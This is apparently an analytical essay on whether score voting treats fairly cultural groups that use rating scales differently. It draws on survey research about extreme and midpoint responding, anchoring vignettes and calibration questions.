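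Hillinger replies that even if economists don't need measurable utility to explain shopping, it doesn't follow that we can do without it in elections. Unless a decision is unanimous, some people gain and others lose, so anyone who defends it is at least implicitly judging that the gains outweigh the losses. He also argues that Z would give a voter no reason to change her scores for X and Y if she uses a scale that doesn't depend on who is running. This second reply works only for voters who judge candidates against a fixed standard rather than against each other.

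The philosopher Aki Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (2015) that Arrow and many of his successors confused what voters feel with what they put on a ballot. After Z withdraws, the first two voters still like Y nearly as much as X, but they can no longer show it on their ballots. Comparisons between people concern what voters feel, so they are not built into score voting, and other methods are not free of them.

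Lehtinen grants that nobody can get reliable information about how one person's feelings compare with another's, but argues that voting theorists can make such comparisons anyway. A theorist assumes utilities for an imaginary electorate, runs each voting method on it, and sees how often each one elects the candidate with the highest total utility. The assumed utilities don't favour any method, since they are the same for all of them.

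This is a convincing defence of the welfare standard as a way of comparing voting methods, but Lehtinen does not extend it to real elections. He calls it "preposterously misguided" to assign utilities to the millions who voted in the US presidential election of 2000, because we do not and cannot have that information. His argument therefore does not justify reading a real score total as a measure of voters' satisfaction. It does show how to study differences in scale use, because he treats a voting method as a counting rule plus a theory of how people turn their feelings into votes. He uses that theory to study strategic voting, but it can equally cover a group's habit of giving candidates scores that are close together.

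Arrow's denial seems too strong. He showed that people's choices do not reveal how their feelings compare, but that doesn't mean there is no fact about how they compare. If he were right, nobody could claim that score voting maximises satisfaction. Nobody could complain that it undercounts a group with narrow gaps between its scores either, since there would be no true gap to compare with the written one. Only the procedural standard would remain.

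Arrow later came to view scored ballots more favorably. In a 2012 interview with the Center for Election Science, published in part on Smith's website as *Nobelist Ken Arrow now endorses Score Voting*, he said that a score system with "three or four classes" was "probably the best" because scoring collects more information than other methods. This reason does not imply that one voter's gap between scores is comparable with another's.

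### Equal options and equal influence

Smith is right that the rules count every 6 the same, but voters with the same options have equal influence only if they are about equally likely to use them. The 55 voters who halved the gaps between their scores lost by the same margin as if half of them had stayed home and the rest had scored exactly as they felt.

Most people accept an election in which one group votes less than another, at least when the members of that group had a reasonable chance to vote. But someone who stays at home knows that she has not voted, whereas a voter who writes 6.5 and 4.5 out of habit probably thinks she has cast a full vote. In this respect, such a voter is more like someone who has spoiled her ballot by mistake. If a confusing form led one community to spoil far more ballots than another, many people would call the election unfair, even though everyone had the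 same form and officials applied the same rule. So the procedural standard is plausible only if it also requires that voters can reasonably be expected to understand what their marks do.

The comparison with spoiled ballots is limited because officials can identify spoiled ballots but cannot tell when a voter's scores are close together out of habit.

A voter who scores cautiously out of cultural habit may not have chosen to have less influence. Balinski and Laraki point out that on the French 0 to 20 scale, marks of 18 and above are unheard of in literature and philosophy. Suppose a voter brought up on those marks gives her favourite candidate 14 and the one she dislikes 6. A voter who writes 20 and 0 moves the race between the two candidates two and a half times as far. If she learns this and wants to change her ballot, she had not meant to give up that influence. If she keeps her scores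 because she thinks no politician deserves a 20, she has knowingly accepted less influence, much as an abstainer does. It doesn't matter that she learned this attitude at school, since people also learn many of their political values from their families and communities, and we still count the resulting votes.

By the welfare standard, her ballot may be wrong even in the second case. If she feels as strongly as the voter who wrote 20 and 0, the count understates her preference, even if she is happy with that.

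Advocates can teach voters to use the whole scale. In the short encyclopedia entry *Range voting*, Smith advises giving 99 to the best candidate and 0 to the worst on a scale from 0 to 99. If everyone did this in a race between two candidates, stretch would no longer depend on culture, but the ballots would not show how strongly anyone felt. Suppose the 55 really feel 6.5 for X and 4.5 for Y, while the 45 feel 4 for X and 8 for Y. The sum favours Y, but if everyone uses the full scale, X wins 55 votes to 45, as in an ordinary majority election. Teaching voters to use the whole scale can therefore make the election fairer by the procedural standard but worse by the welfare standard.

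It isn't clear how many voters would use the whole scale without such advice. Smith and two colleagues asked 122 voters leaving the polls in the 2004 US presidential election to score seven candidates from 0 to 100, and only a minority used the full range. Hillinger, who reports the result, takes it as a sign that they were voting sincerely and not strategically. We would expect the same result if they had not realised that a narrower range gave them less influence, or if they knew that their scores would not affect the election.

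### What evidence would bear on each standard

To apply the welfare standard, we would need to know how each group turns preferences into numbers, and that requires a unit of feeling that does not depend on the rating scale. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) revive the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion to use just noticeable differences, the smallest differences a person can detect, as that unit. If two voters could each detect eight steps between X and Y, we would count their gaps as equal, whatever scores they gave. This might work for the sweetness of a drink, but it is harder to see how to find the smallest noticeable difference between candidates for mayor.

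Perfect measurement may not be necessary. Lehtinen proposes that theorists should let no voter's utility count more than twice as much as another's, because larger differences would make it hard to explain why each person has one vote. His limit applies to the utilities that theorists assume. It would be too loose for ballots, because a much smaller difference in stretch changed the winner of the 55/45 election.

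Testing the procedural standard, with the added condition about understanding, requires much less evidence. A researcher could have people from different groups fill in score ballots, explain that the gap between two candidates' scores determines a voter's influence on the race between them, and let everyone revise their scores. If one group widened its gaps much more than the others, its members had probably misunderstood how their scores counted. If the gaps did not change, the procedural complaint would be weak, though the ballots might still misstate how strongly the voters felt.

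## Surveys that compare countries and ethnic groups

Advocates of score voting propose printing digits on the ballot instead of words, so that different groups will not read it differently. Smith (2013), in *Rating Scale Research relevant to score voting*, looked through about 100 papers and recommended a ballot with ten numbered levels and words only at the two ends. He suggested that words may put weaker speakers of English at a disadvantage, whereas digits are "comprehensible to all cultures and all ethno-lingual groups".

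One reason for doubt is an experiment, cited in Smith's own review, in which German adults rated their success in life on an 11-point scale. The words at the ends of the scale stayed the same, but 34% chose one of the lowest six points when the scale ran from 0 to 10, compared with 13% when it ran from −5 to +5. The respondents presumably used the numbers to interpret the words. If so, people in different countries may interpret the same numbers differently.

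### How researchers count extreme answers

Researchers usually measure extreme responding as the share of a person's answers that fall on the end points, so someone who marks 1 or 7 on 12 of 60 seven-point questions scores 20%. They measure midpoint responding the same way. They may measure acquiescence as the share of "agree" answers, or as a person's average over a set of statements, about half of which contradict the other half.

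A high count of extreme answers is more likely to reflect habit when the questions cover unrelated topics. If all 60 questions are about school, someone who loves school will answer 7 again and again and look like an extreme responder, although she has only one strong opinion. If the questions are about her family, her breakfast, her pets and her savings, no single opinion can make all her answers extreme.

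Researchers who use existing surveys have to find unrelated questions among those already asked. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, used data from more than 40 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, which each year asks national samples a common set of questions. Three of her five surveys had enough questions to choose from, and in these she repeatedly removed the question most closely related to the rest until ten loosely related ones remained. The results were similar to those from the full sets of questions.

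Other measures of the habit of choosing end points include the standard deviation of each person's answers. In *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures*, Peterson, Rhi-Perez and Albaum compared five measures on 6,146 people from 36 countries. A simple count of each person's end-point answers was slightly more reliable than the other measures and slightly better at telling people apart. The count rose with the variance of an attitude score but was unrelated to its average, as expected of a measure of how widely people spread their answers.

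Counting how often people choose the end points of a scale can still mislead when many answers fall at one end. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), 331 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy each gave 36 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The Argentines and Italians chose an end point for 48% of their ratings and the Japanese for only 26%, but the Japanese spread their ratings more widely, with an average standard deviation of 1.17 compared with about 1.0 in the other two groups. The Argentine and Italian averages were close to 2, which suggests that most of their extreme answers were 1s. The samples are small, but they show that a group can use the end points more often and still leave smaller gaps between its ratings, and an election depends on those gaps.

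### Students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared eleventh-grade students in Sendai in Japan, Taipei in Taiwan, Edmonton and Calgary in Canada, and the Minneapolis area and Fairfax County in the United States. The 5,162 students answered 57 questions on seven-point scales, mostly about school, such as how important going to college was to them and how nervous they got during a test. Bilingual researchers wrote the questionnaire in English, Chinese and Japanese at the same time, which should have limited translation problems. The table gives the average number of times, out of 57, that students chose the midpoint or an end point.

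| | Students | Midpoint (4) | End points (1 or 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 944 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Taiwan | 1,357 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Canada | 687 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| United States | 2,174 | 11.7 | 15.0 |

The East Asian students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did. The Americans chose the end points more often than the other groups, while the Canadians chose them about as often as the Japanese.

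Chen and colleagues call these differences small, which is fair for the end points, where Americans and Japanese differed by 2 answers out of 57 and the standard deviation among students was 8 or more. The gap in midpoints was larger, at 5.3 answers, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Even so, most of the variation was among students in the same country. The published test statistics imply that country accounted for about 10% of the variation in midpoint use and 2% of the variation in end-point use.

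They then checked whether response style had distorted the comparison of averages. First they reduced the seven points to three (low, middle and high), so that a student's tendency to choose the ends of the scale no longer affected the averages. Then they also dropped the midpoint answers. The averages for Japan and the United States differed significantly on 47 questions with the original scale, 46 after the first step and 47 after the second. The correction mattered more where the original differences were smaller. Between Canada and the United States, the number of significant differences fell from 27 to 16.

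This is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether Japanese students rate themselves lower than American students do. It is less reassuring for an election, because two groups' averages can stay in the same order even if one group scores the candidates so close together that it has less influence on the result. The Canadian result also suggests that scale use matters most when two averages are close, as the totals of two leading candidates often are.

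### Comparisons of many countries

Anne-Wil Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* summarises a 26-country mail survey in which respondents in Japan agreed least, disagreed most and chose the midpoint most. Respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong also favoured the midpoint, while those in Malaysia and India did nearly the opposite. Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans agreed more readily than Northern and Western Europeans. In Eastern Europe, Russians and Poles tended to disagree and avoid the middle, while Bulgarians and Lithuanians did the reverse. A label such as "Asian" or "East European" is therefore a poor predictor of how someone will use a scale.

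Harzing and her collaborators later found that lengthening the scale from five points to seven reduced the differences in the use of the middle and the ends, and that asking people to rank the options removed them. In a third study, published in 2012, they used ten-point scales, which are closer to a score ballot. Chinese people in China and in Australia, Anglo-Australians and two groups of German students judged whether various workplace behaviours were more typically Australian or Chinese, then rated the performance of an employee who behaved that way.

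The Chinese respondents used the middle of the scale more than the others did. But respondents overall gave more extreme answers when the ends of the scale stood for opposites (Australian and Chinese) than when they stood for low and high performance. Respondents who had studied differences between countries also gave more extreme answers on the scale from Australian to Chinese, but not on the performance scale. So the same person may give extreme ratings in one task and moderate ratings in another, and voters who know more about politics may leave wider gaps between candidates' scores than those who know less.

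Researchers disagree about how stable the national differences are. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which estimates of national acquiescence from different surveys correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the questions and samples differed. But *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras, 2006) reports that the differences between nationalities changed when the form of the questions changed.

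Smith and colleagues' results may explain part of the disagreement. They gave people two kinds of question, one asking how far they agreed with a statement and the other how much they resembled a person in a short description. Acquiescence on one kind had little relation to acquiescence on the other. Extreme responding, which matters more for a score total, did carry over between them, so it seems to be the steadier style.

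*Effects of survey administration mode on response profiles are predictable* compared 29 countries and found that patterns of answers differed between methods of data collection, partly because of extreme responding. A voter alone in a booth may therefore use a scale differently than she would on the telephone with an interviewer.

### Groups that vote in the same elections

Differences in scale use between Hispanic and non-Hispanic Americans can affect elections more than differences between Japan and Argentina, because Hispanic and non-Hispanic Americans vote together. *Extreme Response Style among U.S. Hispanics vs. Non-Hispanics* (Cerda and Basar, 2010) reports telephone interviews with 358 Hispanic and 302 non-Hispanic adults about subjects on which people rarely change their minds in a few days, such as family, breakfast and health. The respondents first answered five of the questions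 on five-point scales with a label for every point. Within three days, 146 of the Hispanic and 102 of the non-Hispanic respondents answered them again on ten-point scales with labels only at the ends.

On the ten-point scale, 30% of the Hispanic respondents chose an end point for at least four of the five questions, compared with 18% of the others. There was no clear gap on the five-point scale. If the Hispanic respondents had felt more strongly about breakfast and family, we would expect some gap on both scales. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the extra points or the missing labels caused the difference. Language may also have played a part, since more than half of the Hispanic interviews were in Spanish. For ballots, Smith recommends the same format that produced the gap, with ten levels and words only at the ends.

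In two 1984 papers described by Chen and colleagues, Bachman and O'Malley found that Black American adolescents were more likely than white American adolescents to choose "agree" or "disagree" over "mostly agree" or "mostly disagree". They suggested that this habit might account for differences in self-esteem that surveys often reported between the two groups. If adults behaved the same way on score ballots, Black voters would tend to leave wider gaps between candidates' scores than white voters who felt the same, and each would have more influence on the total. The two groups have long favoured different parties, so this difference could affect election results.

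Harzing's 26-country survey included two ethnic groups in Malaysia. The response habits of Malaysian-born Chinese generally fell between those of Malays and those of respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong. A community may therefore keep its response habits, perhaps in a weaker form, even after living alongside another for a long time.

### Translated labels

Speakers of different languages in one country may see differently worded scales. In the 2004 International Social Survey, German-speaking Swiss respondents could choose "stimme zu" (agree), while the same point on the French version was "plutôt d'accord" (rather agree). Unlike German speakers, French speakers who agreed without reservation therefore had a reason to choose the end point instead.

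Villar compared countries that used a plain "agree" label with countries where translators had softened it to something like "somewhat agree". In all five surveys, people chose the end points more often where the label was softer, by about 7 percentage points in 2000 and 24 in 2002. The wording accounted for between 28% and 67% of the variation between countries in how often people chose the end points. Only six to eight countries used a softened label in any one survey, and nobody assigned the labels at random, so something else these countries share may explain part of the effect.

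Even with that reservation, Villar's finding supports Smith's case for using digits. Some apparent differences in national temperament come from how the words on the scale were translated, and a ballot with no words between the two ends of its scale would avoid this.

Digits can also help measure how strong a label sounds. Mohler, Smith and Harkness (1998), in *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales*, asked 117 Americans and 221 Germans to place phrases on a scale from 0 to 20 according to how much agreement they expressed. These are some of the averages:

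| Phrase | Americans | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Completely agree / stimme völlig zu | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Strongly agree / stimme voll und ganz zu | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| Agree / stimme zu | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| In the middle / in der Mitte | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Disagree / lehne ab | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Completely disagree / lehne völlig ab | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The Germans rated "stimme zu" ("agree") almost as high as the strongest phrases on the list, which leaves little room above it on a scale of agreement. Both groups gave nearly the same numbers to the middle and to complete agreement or disagreement. This suggests that they used the numbers alike and that the difference lies in the word, though Mohler and colleagues do not rule out that Germans rate differently.

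They also doubt that the method would work everywhere. People elsewhere may have lucky and unlucky numbers, may have grown up with different school marks, or may have little practice in rating things with numbers above 9. These differences are reasons to expect trouble with a ballot that uses digits too, and translating the ballot would not remove them.

The language of a questionnaire can affect answers, apart from the wording of its labels. In Harzing's 26-country survey, people chose the middle of the scale more often when they answered in English and the ends more often when they answered in their native language. Those with better English used the ends more. Voters reading a ballot in a second language might likewise use the ends less.

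### Culture, personality and education

A common cultural explanation for extreme responding is individualism, the tendency to see oneself as independent of one's group. According to this explanation, people in collectivist cultures prefer not to stand out, and where Confucian tradition values moderation they may choose a middling answer out of modesty. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing students within Japan, Taiwan and the United States. In all three places, students who agreed more with individualist statements, such as that people should be themselves rather than act like the other kids, chose the end points more often and the midpoint less often. The correlations with the combined individualism score were no higher than 0.24, so individualism explained at most about 6% of the variation among students. The score was a rough measure because its four questions did not correlate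 very well with one another.

Comparisons between countries conflict. Smith and colleagues describe a study of business managers in 38 nations in which extreme responding was stronger in more individualist countries. Harzing found more answers at the positive end in countries with higher collectivism and in those with higher power distance, the extent to which people in a society accept unequal power. Peterson and colleagues found a link between power distance and extreme responding. After Villar took translated labels into account, however, few of the cultural scores were consistently related to extreme responding.

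Villar plausibly explains the confusion by suggesting that collectivism may lead people to follow their own group's norm, whatever it is. She notes that researchers have found much extreme responding in Mexico and little in Taiwan, though they class both as collectivist.

Personality may explain how a person uses a scale better than national culture does. In *Personality, culture and extreme response style*, models that included personality traits fitted the data better than models with cultural values alone. Openness to experience had the strongest link to extreme responding, though all the effects were small. Smith and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as self-reliant, consistent and different from others chose the end points more often on both kinds of question.

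Education may also matter, though its effect is uncertain. People with more schooling chose the end points less often in three of Villar's five surveys and more often in the other two. If education does affect scale use, it could matter even in an election where all voters share a culture, since candidates often draw their support from voters with different amounts of schooling.

### Habit or strong feeling

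The main weakness of all these surveys is that nobody knows the respondents' true opinions, so rating habits are as hard to distinguish from strong feelings as they are on a ballot. The American students may really have had firmer views about school than the Japanese students. Asking about unrelated subjects makes this explanation less likely, but a group could still hold strong opinions on many things.

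A better test compares the ratings with other data. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen's *Response Styles In Rating Scales* (2004) used three sets of marketing data, each with representative samples from at least three of Greece, Italy, Spain, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Acquiescence and extreme responding were both stronger in the Mediterranean countries than in northwestern Europe. The ratings did not match national consumer statistics or the behavior people reported, which is hard to explain if the Mediterranean respondents were simply more enthusiastic.

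Another approach is to ask about facts, which leaves less room for strength of feeling. *Response styles in factual items* uses factual questions that people answered on rating scales in a large international survey of adults' skills. The differences between countries resembled those in an earlier study of attitudes and self-evaluations. Facts differ between countries too, but there is no obvious reason for them to differ in the same pattern as attitudes. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* goes further by having everyone rate the same imaginary people, and extreme responding also varied between its samples.

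Psychologists have recently argued over whether a study of love should correct for differences in how people use rating scales. In data from 45 countries, the reported intensity of love rose with a country's level of development up to a point and then fell. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalysed the data in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, using a model that allows each country its own tendency to choose the outer points of the scale. The estimated curve became about a third flatter, and the data no longer ruled out the possibility that there was no curve.

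Sorokowski and Kowal (2024), two of the original researchers, replied that countries with high average ratings for love did not have high averages for social media use, as they would if a national habit had raised both. They added that Greeks, whom van Herk's group had found to be the most extreme, had the second-lowest average for love in their own sample. These points are evidence against a national shift but not against a difference in stretch, because someone who favours both ends of the scale need not have a higher average. Their warning that a correction can remove real differences along with the habit is better supported, because the model cannot distinguish a national habit of choosing the outer points from a larger share of people with intense feelings.

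### Variation within countries

Sorokowski and Kowal also argue that people differ more within countries than between them, and that this seems to hold for response styles. The surveys support this. Smith and colleagues studied 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found that only 25% to 28% of the variation in acquiescence and extreme responding lay between groups. The researchers recruited people partly through their own social networks, so some of the difference between groups may reflect whom they knew. In Villar's national samples, 12% to 29% of the variation in extreme responding was between countries, depending on the year, compared with only 8% to 12% of the variation in use of the midpoint.

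If a quarter of the variation lies between groups, two members of the same group typically differ about 1.7 times as much as the averages of two groups do. A voter's nationality or ethnicity would therefore be a poor guide to how she will fill in a ballot.

Differences between groups account for the smaller share of the variation, but they can still matter more in an election. Individual habits may roughly cancel out across the electorate, while a difference between two communities that support different candidates does not.

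Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence of variation within countries in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?* They used the attitude questions that 15-year-olds answered between 2000 and 2022 in PISA, an international programme that tests students' reading, mathematics and science. They treated each set of questions in each country and year as a separate dataset, 1,457 in all. For each dataset, they tested whether the answers depended only on the attitude being measured and the wording of the questions, or also on a personal tendency to choose the two outer categories. The model without this tendency was not the best fit in any dataset.

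They also examined whether the tendency was linked to the attitude itself, for example whether students who were anxious about mathematics chose the outer categories more than other students. This is close to the covariance that determines whether scale use can change a winner. In the family of models that fitted best in four fifths of the datasets, the correlation was about zero on average, though positive in some datasets and negative in others. But the models treat all students in a country as one population, so they could miss a difference between two of its communities.

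## Studies in which everyone rates the same thing

Researchers can separate people's rating habits from their opinions by having everyone rate the same object. If a hundred people rate how dark the same grey circle is, the differences between their ratings should come from how they use the scale and how carefully they answer. A question whose true answer is the same for everyone is called a calibration question.

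Two calibration questions are enough to separate a shift from a stretch. Suppose Anna rates a pale circle 30 and a dark one 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ben rates them 40 and 60. Ben's gap is half as wide as Anna's, and his ratings equal 25 plus half of hers. If Ben gives a candidate 65, Anna would presumably give 80 to a candidate she felt the same way about. A single circle might not have revealed this difference, since both would have given 50 to a circle halfway between the two.

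This reasoning holds only if everyone sees the same thing in the object and people use the scale for that object as they do for candidates. Objects that easily satisfy one condition tend to make the other doubtful. People mostly agree about circles, for example, but because circles are not much like politicians, people may use the scale differently for the two.

### Anchoring vignettes

The best-known method uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon introduced it in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). In their main example, people in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

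Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. This was hard to believe, because Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for about 70 years, while Chinese citizens could not vote for their national leaders.

King and his colleagues also asked the respondents to rate how much say several imaginary people had. All of these people lacked clean drinking water. One woman and her neighbours were backing an opposition candidate who had promised to deal with the problem and looked likely to win. One man could not vote, felt that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence.

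The simplest correction compares each person's answer about herself with her answers about the imaginary people. Suppose Rosa, in Mexico, and Mei, in China, both say that they have "little say". Rosa gives the man who suffers in silence "no say at all", so she sees herself as better off than he is. Mei gives him "some say", so she sees herself as worse off. These two vignettes give five possible positions: below the man, level with him, between him and the woman, level with her, and above her. When the researchers compared the two countries on positions of this kind instead of on the original answers, the order reversed, and Mexicans had more say than the Chinese. Many Chinese respondents had placed themselves below the man who suffered in silence.

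The example shows that comparing raw answers can be badly misleading. It is less worrying for score voting, because the Chinese respondents seem to have applied a more lenient standard both to themselves and to the people in the vignettes. This mostly shifts all of their ratings in the same direction, which usually cancels out in a score election.

The correction also loses information that a score count needs, because it shows that Mei is below the man in the vignette but not how far below. Benjamin and colleagues point out that it gives only an order, and that researchers have developed it only for scales with a few possible answers. A statistical version called HOPIT estimates where each group draws the line between one answer and the next. It lets researchers show the vignettes to only some respondents and apply the result to the rest.

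### Doubts about vignettes

King and his colleagues stated two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the answer categories the same way when rating themselves as when rating the people in the vignettes. It would fail if someone were modest about her own influence but generous about a stranger's. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the quality being rated, apart from random error. It would fail if Chinese readers imagined that a man without a vote could still petition a local official, but Mexican readers did not.

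The economist Angus Deaton has doubted that people in different circumstances can rate the same imaginary person. As Benjamin and colleagues describe his argument, people whose own lives are very different from the one in the vignette may be unable to imagine it fully, and they will end up rating different things because they will misimagine it in different ways. Respondents may also fill in missing details from their own lives. Deaton suggested testing response consistency by checking whether people rate themselves the same as an imaginary person whose situation matches theirs.

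Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), using data on the memory and physical functioning of older people in England. To test equivalence, they checked whether some kinds of respondent consistently saw a larger difference between two vignettes than others. To test consistency, they compared people's answers with objective measures of their functioning. Both assumptions failed, although a weaker test did not reject consistency for memory and other mental abilities.

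The most direct evidence across countries comes from health surveys. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015), Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues tested World Health Organization vignettes on more than 50,000 people in ten countries. The results for response consistency were encouraging, but vignette equivalence failed substantially, both between countries and between social groups. People in different places seemed to read the same description as a different state of health. Vignettes are therefore least reliable for comparing cultures, which is what King's group designed them to do.

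Vignettes can still be useful for studying scale use. Measuring how high a country's standards are requires every vignette to mean the same thing everywhere. But a researcher who only wants to know how widely people spread their ratings can use a large and varied set, and misunderstandings of particular vignettes may partly average out.

### Thirty imaginary people

René Mõttus and colleagues used vignettes in this second way in *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*. They had 2,965 university students rate their own conscientiousness and then that of 30 imaginary people. The students came from 20 countries but formed 22 samples, because China supplied three. The vignettes covered six aspects of conscientiousness, such as order and self-discipline, at five levels from very low to very high. For each vignette, the students marked one of five positions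 between two opposite descriptions.

Students who gave many of the lowest possible ratings in one half of the vignettes also tended to give many of the highest possible ratings in the other half. This suggests that students differ in how widely they spread their ratings across the scale, rather than in how high they rate overall.

The table shows nine of the samples. The second column leaves out ratings at the midpoint. The last column is the average distance of a rating from the midpoint, counting the ends as two steps away and the points next to them as one. It can be calculated from the other two columns.

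| Sample | Share of other ratings at an end | Share of all ratings at the midpoint | Average steps from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 49% | 14% | 1.28 |
| South Korea | 56% | 14% | 1.34 |
| Germany | 58% | 14% | 1.36 |
| Japan | 59% | 13% | 1.38 |
| Beijing | 64% | 11% | 1.46 |
| United States | 67% | 14% | 1.44 |
| Poland | 70% | 12% | 1.50 |
| Burkina Faso | 71% | 12% | 1.50 |
| Changchun | 72% | 14% | 1.48 |

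Chinese samples had both the lowest and the highest use of the ends of the scale. Germany was next to Japan and South Korea, while Malaysia and the Philippines were near the top with Poland and several African countries. Most European samples were in the middle, as were the Australians and Americans. These results do not fit a simple contrast between East and West.

The last column roughly measures the differences in stretch. The Japanese ratings were about 96% as far from the midpoint as the American ones. The widest difference among the 22 samples was between Hong Kong and Burkina Faso, with a ratio of about 0.85. That is slightly above the 0.82 at which the result of the 55/45 election changed. But students who already used the ends of a five-point scale could not spread their ratings further, so the differences might be larger on a scale from 0 to 10.

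Translation cannot explain all of the differences. Students in Hong Kong and Beijing read the same Chinese version, yet those in Beijing used the ends of the scale much more. Changchun had a separate translation, which may have contributed to its place at the other extreme. After allowing for age and sex, differences between samples accounted for only 8% of the variation in use of the ends and 6% in use of the midpoint.

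Mõttus and colleagues wanted to explain why people in poorer countries tend to describe themselves as more conscientious than people in richer ones do, although within a country conscientious people tend to live longer and do better. Because most students rated themselves above the midpoint, a preference for the ends of the scale would raise their average ratings. The samples that used the ends most when rating the imaginary people did tend to report the most conscientiousness, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

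When the researchers adjusted each sample's average for its use of the scale's ends and midpoint, the ranking changed a good deal. Hong Kong rose 11 places out of 22, Germany rose 8 and South Korea 7. Malaysia and Changchun fell 7 places each, and Burkina Faso, Poland and the Philippines fell 6. The correlation of conscientiousness with national income weakened from −0.71 to −0.33, and with life expectancy from −0.65 to −0.26.

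The adjustment barely affected comparisons between individual students, whose original and adjusted scores correlated at 0.98. Small differences in rating habits can have little effect on comparisons between individuals, who differ widely, but still change the order of group averages, which are much closer together.

Students who used the ends of the scale more when rating imaginary people also tended to do so when rating themselves. The correlation was 0.26 among individuals and 0.71 among samples. In an earlier analysis of the same data, the team had found that samples that rated the imaginary people highly did not consistently rate themselves highly. In these data, then, the habit of using the ends carried over between tasks better than the habit of rating generously. This is worse for score voting than the reverse would have been, because stretch matters more there than shift.

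The correction could have gone too far. If living in a very conscientious society leads people to judge others in extreme terms, adjusting for extreme ratings would remove a real difference. Mõttus and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because conscientiousness includes caution, which should make people avoid extreme judgments. But they had no measure of conscientiousness that did not depend on ratings, so they could not rule it out.

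### Standardised ratings of the same music

Researchers can also correct for scale use without vignettes, by standardising each person's ratings: they subtract her average and divide by her standard deviation. In August 2026, Matteo Spanio and colleagues did this for their Japanese, Argentine and Italian listeners in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*. The listeners heard clips from a common pool of 100, which an AI model had composed to suggest a sweet, sour, bitter or salty taste. They rated the clips on twelve qualities, including the four tastes, emotions such as sadness, and heat and cold.

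The Japanese, who had used the ends of the scale about half as often as the others, also gave higher ratings on average, at 2.69 compared with 1.98 for the Argentines and 1.97 for the Italians. In the raw data, differences between countries accounted for 6.9% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = .069). After standardisation, they accounted for less than 0.1%.

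Spanio and colleagues conclude that most of the difference in the overall level of the ratings came from scale use, but their calculation cannot show this, because subtracting each listener's own average gives every listener, and therefore every country, an average of 0. The difference would also have vanished if the Japanese listeners really had heard more taste and emotion in the music. The researchers say that the procedure removes differences in level and spread by design. The cohorts also differed in age, averaging 27 in Japan and 42 in Argentina, so nationality may not be the only reason for the raw difference.

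Suppose one person rates three candidates 2, 5 and 8, and another rates them 4, 5 and 6. The first set has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1, so after standardisation both become −1, 0 and 1. This is the right correction if the two people feel the same and one spreads her ratings more widely, but if one of them cares three times as much, it removes the difference in strength of feeling that the ratings were meant to show.

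Standardised ratings can still show whether people in different countries order and space the qualities differently relative to one another, and some of these differences remained. Differences between countries that varied from one quality to another accounted for 2.6% of the variation before standardisation and 2.8% after, by the same measure. When the analysis also took account of which taste the clip was meant to suggest, the figures were 1.6% and 1.8%. Rough and dissonant clips tended to sound sour to Italians, bitter to Argentines, and both to the Japanese. Shifting or stretching a listener's ratings cannot produce this pattern, because it affects sourness and bitterness alike.

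So people may hear different things in the same clip, or understand the word "bitter" differently. If they do, the first condition for a calibration question is not met. In an election, a difference of this kind would be a real disagreement about the candidates, and the count should preserve it.

### Circles, curves and an invented continent

Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors looked for things to rate that people would be more likely to see the same way. They recruited US workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, between June and December 2022. Of the 5,970 who completed the survey, 3,358 answered the necessary questions about themselves and passed strict quality checks. Each respondent rated 33 aspects of their own well-being and answered 18 calibration questions, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

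Half of the calibration questions were visual. Respondents rated the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on an invented continent. The other half were vignettes about memory, access to information and neighbourhood crime, all fairly concrete matters. The researchers grouped the questions in threes, with a low, a middle and a high case on the same screen.

The researchers then compared each respondent's answers with the sample's average answers to the same questions. When they plotted one group's average ratings against another's, the points lay close to a straight line. This supports describing each person by just a shifter and a stretcher. The average respondent has a stretcher of 1.

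Shifters and stretchers both varied a lot between people. A shifter one standard deviation above average added about 8 points out of 100 to a rating. About 95% of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6, so if people carried these habits into an election, a voter at the upper limit would have four times as much weight as one at the lower limit who felt the same. Respondents were also inconsistent from question to question, putting the three cases in a group in the intended order only 68% of the time. The researchers allowed for these random errors when they estimated the spread of the stretchers.

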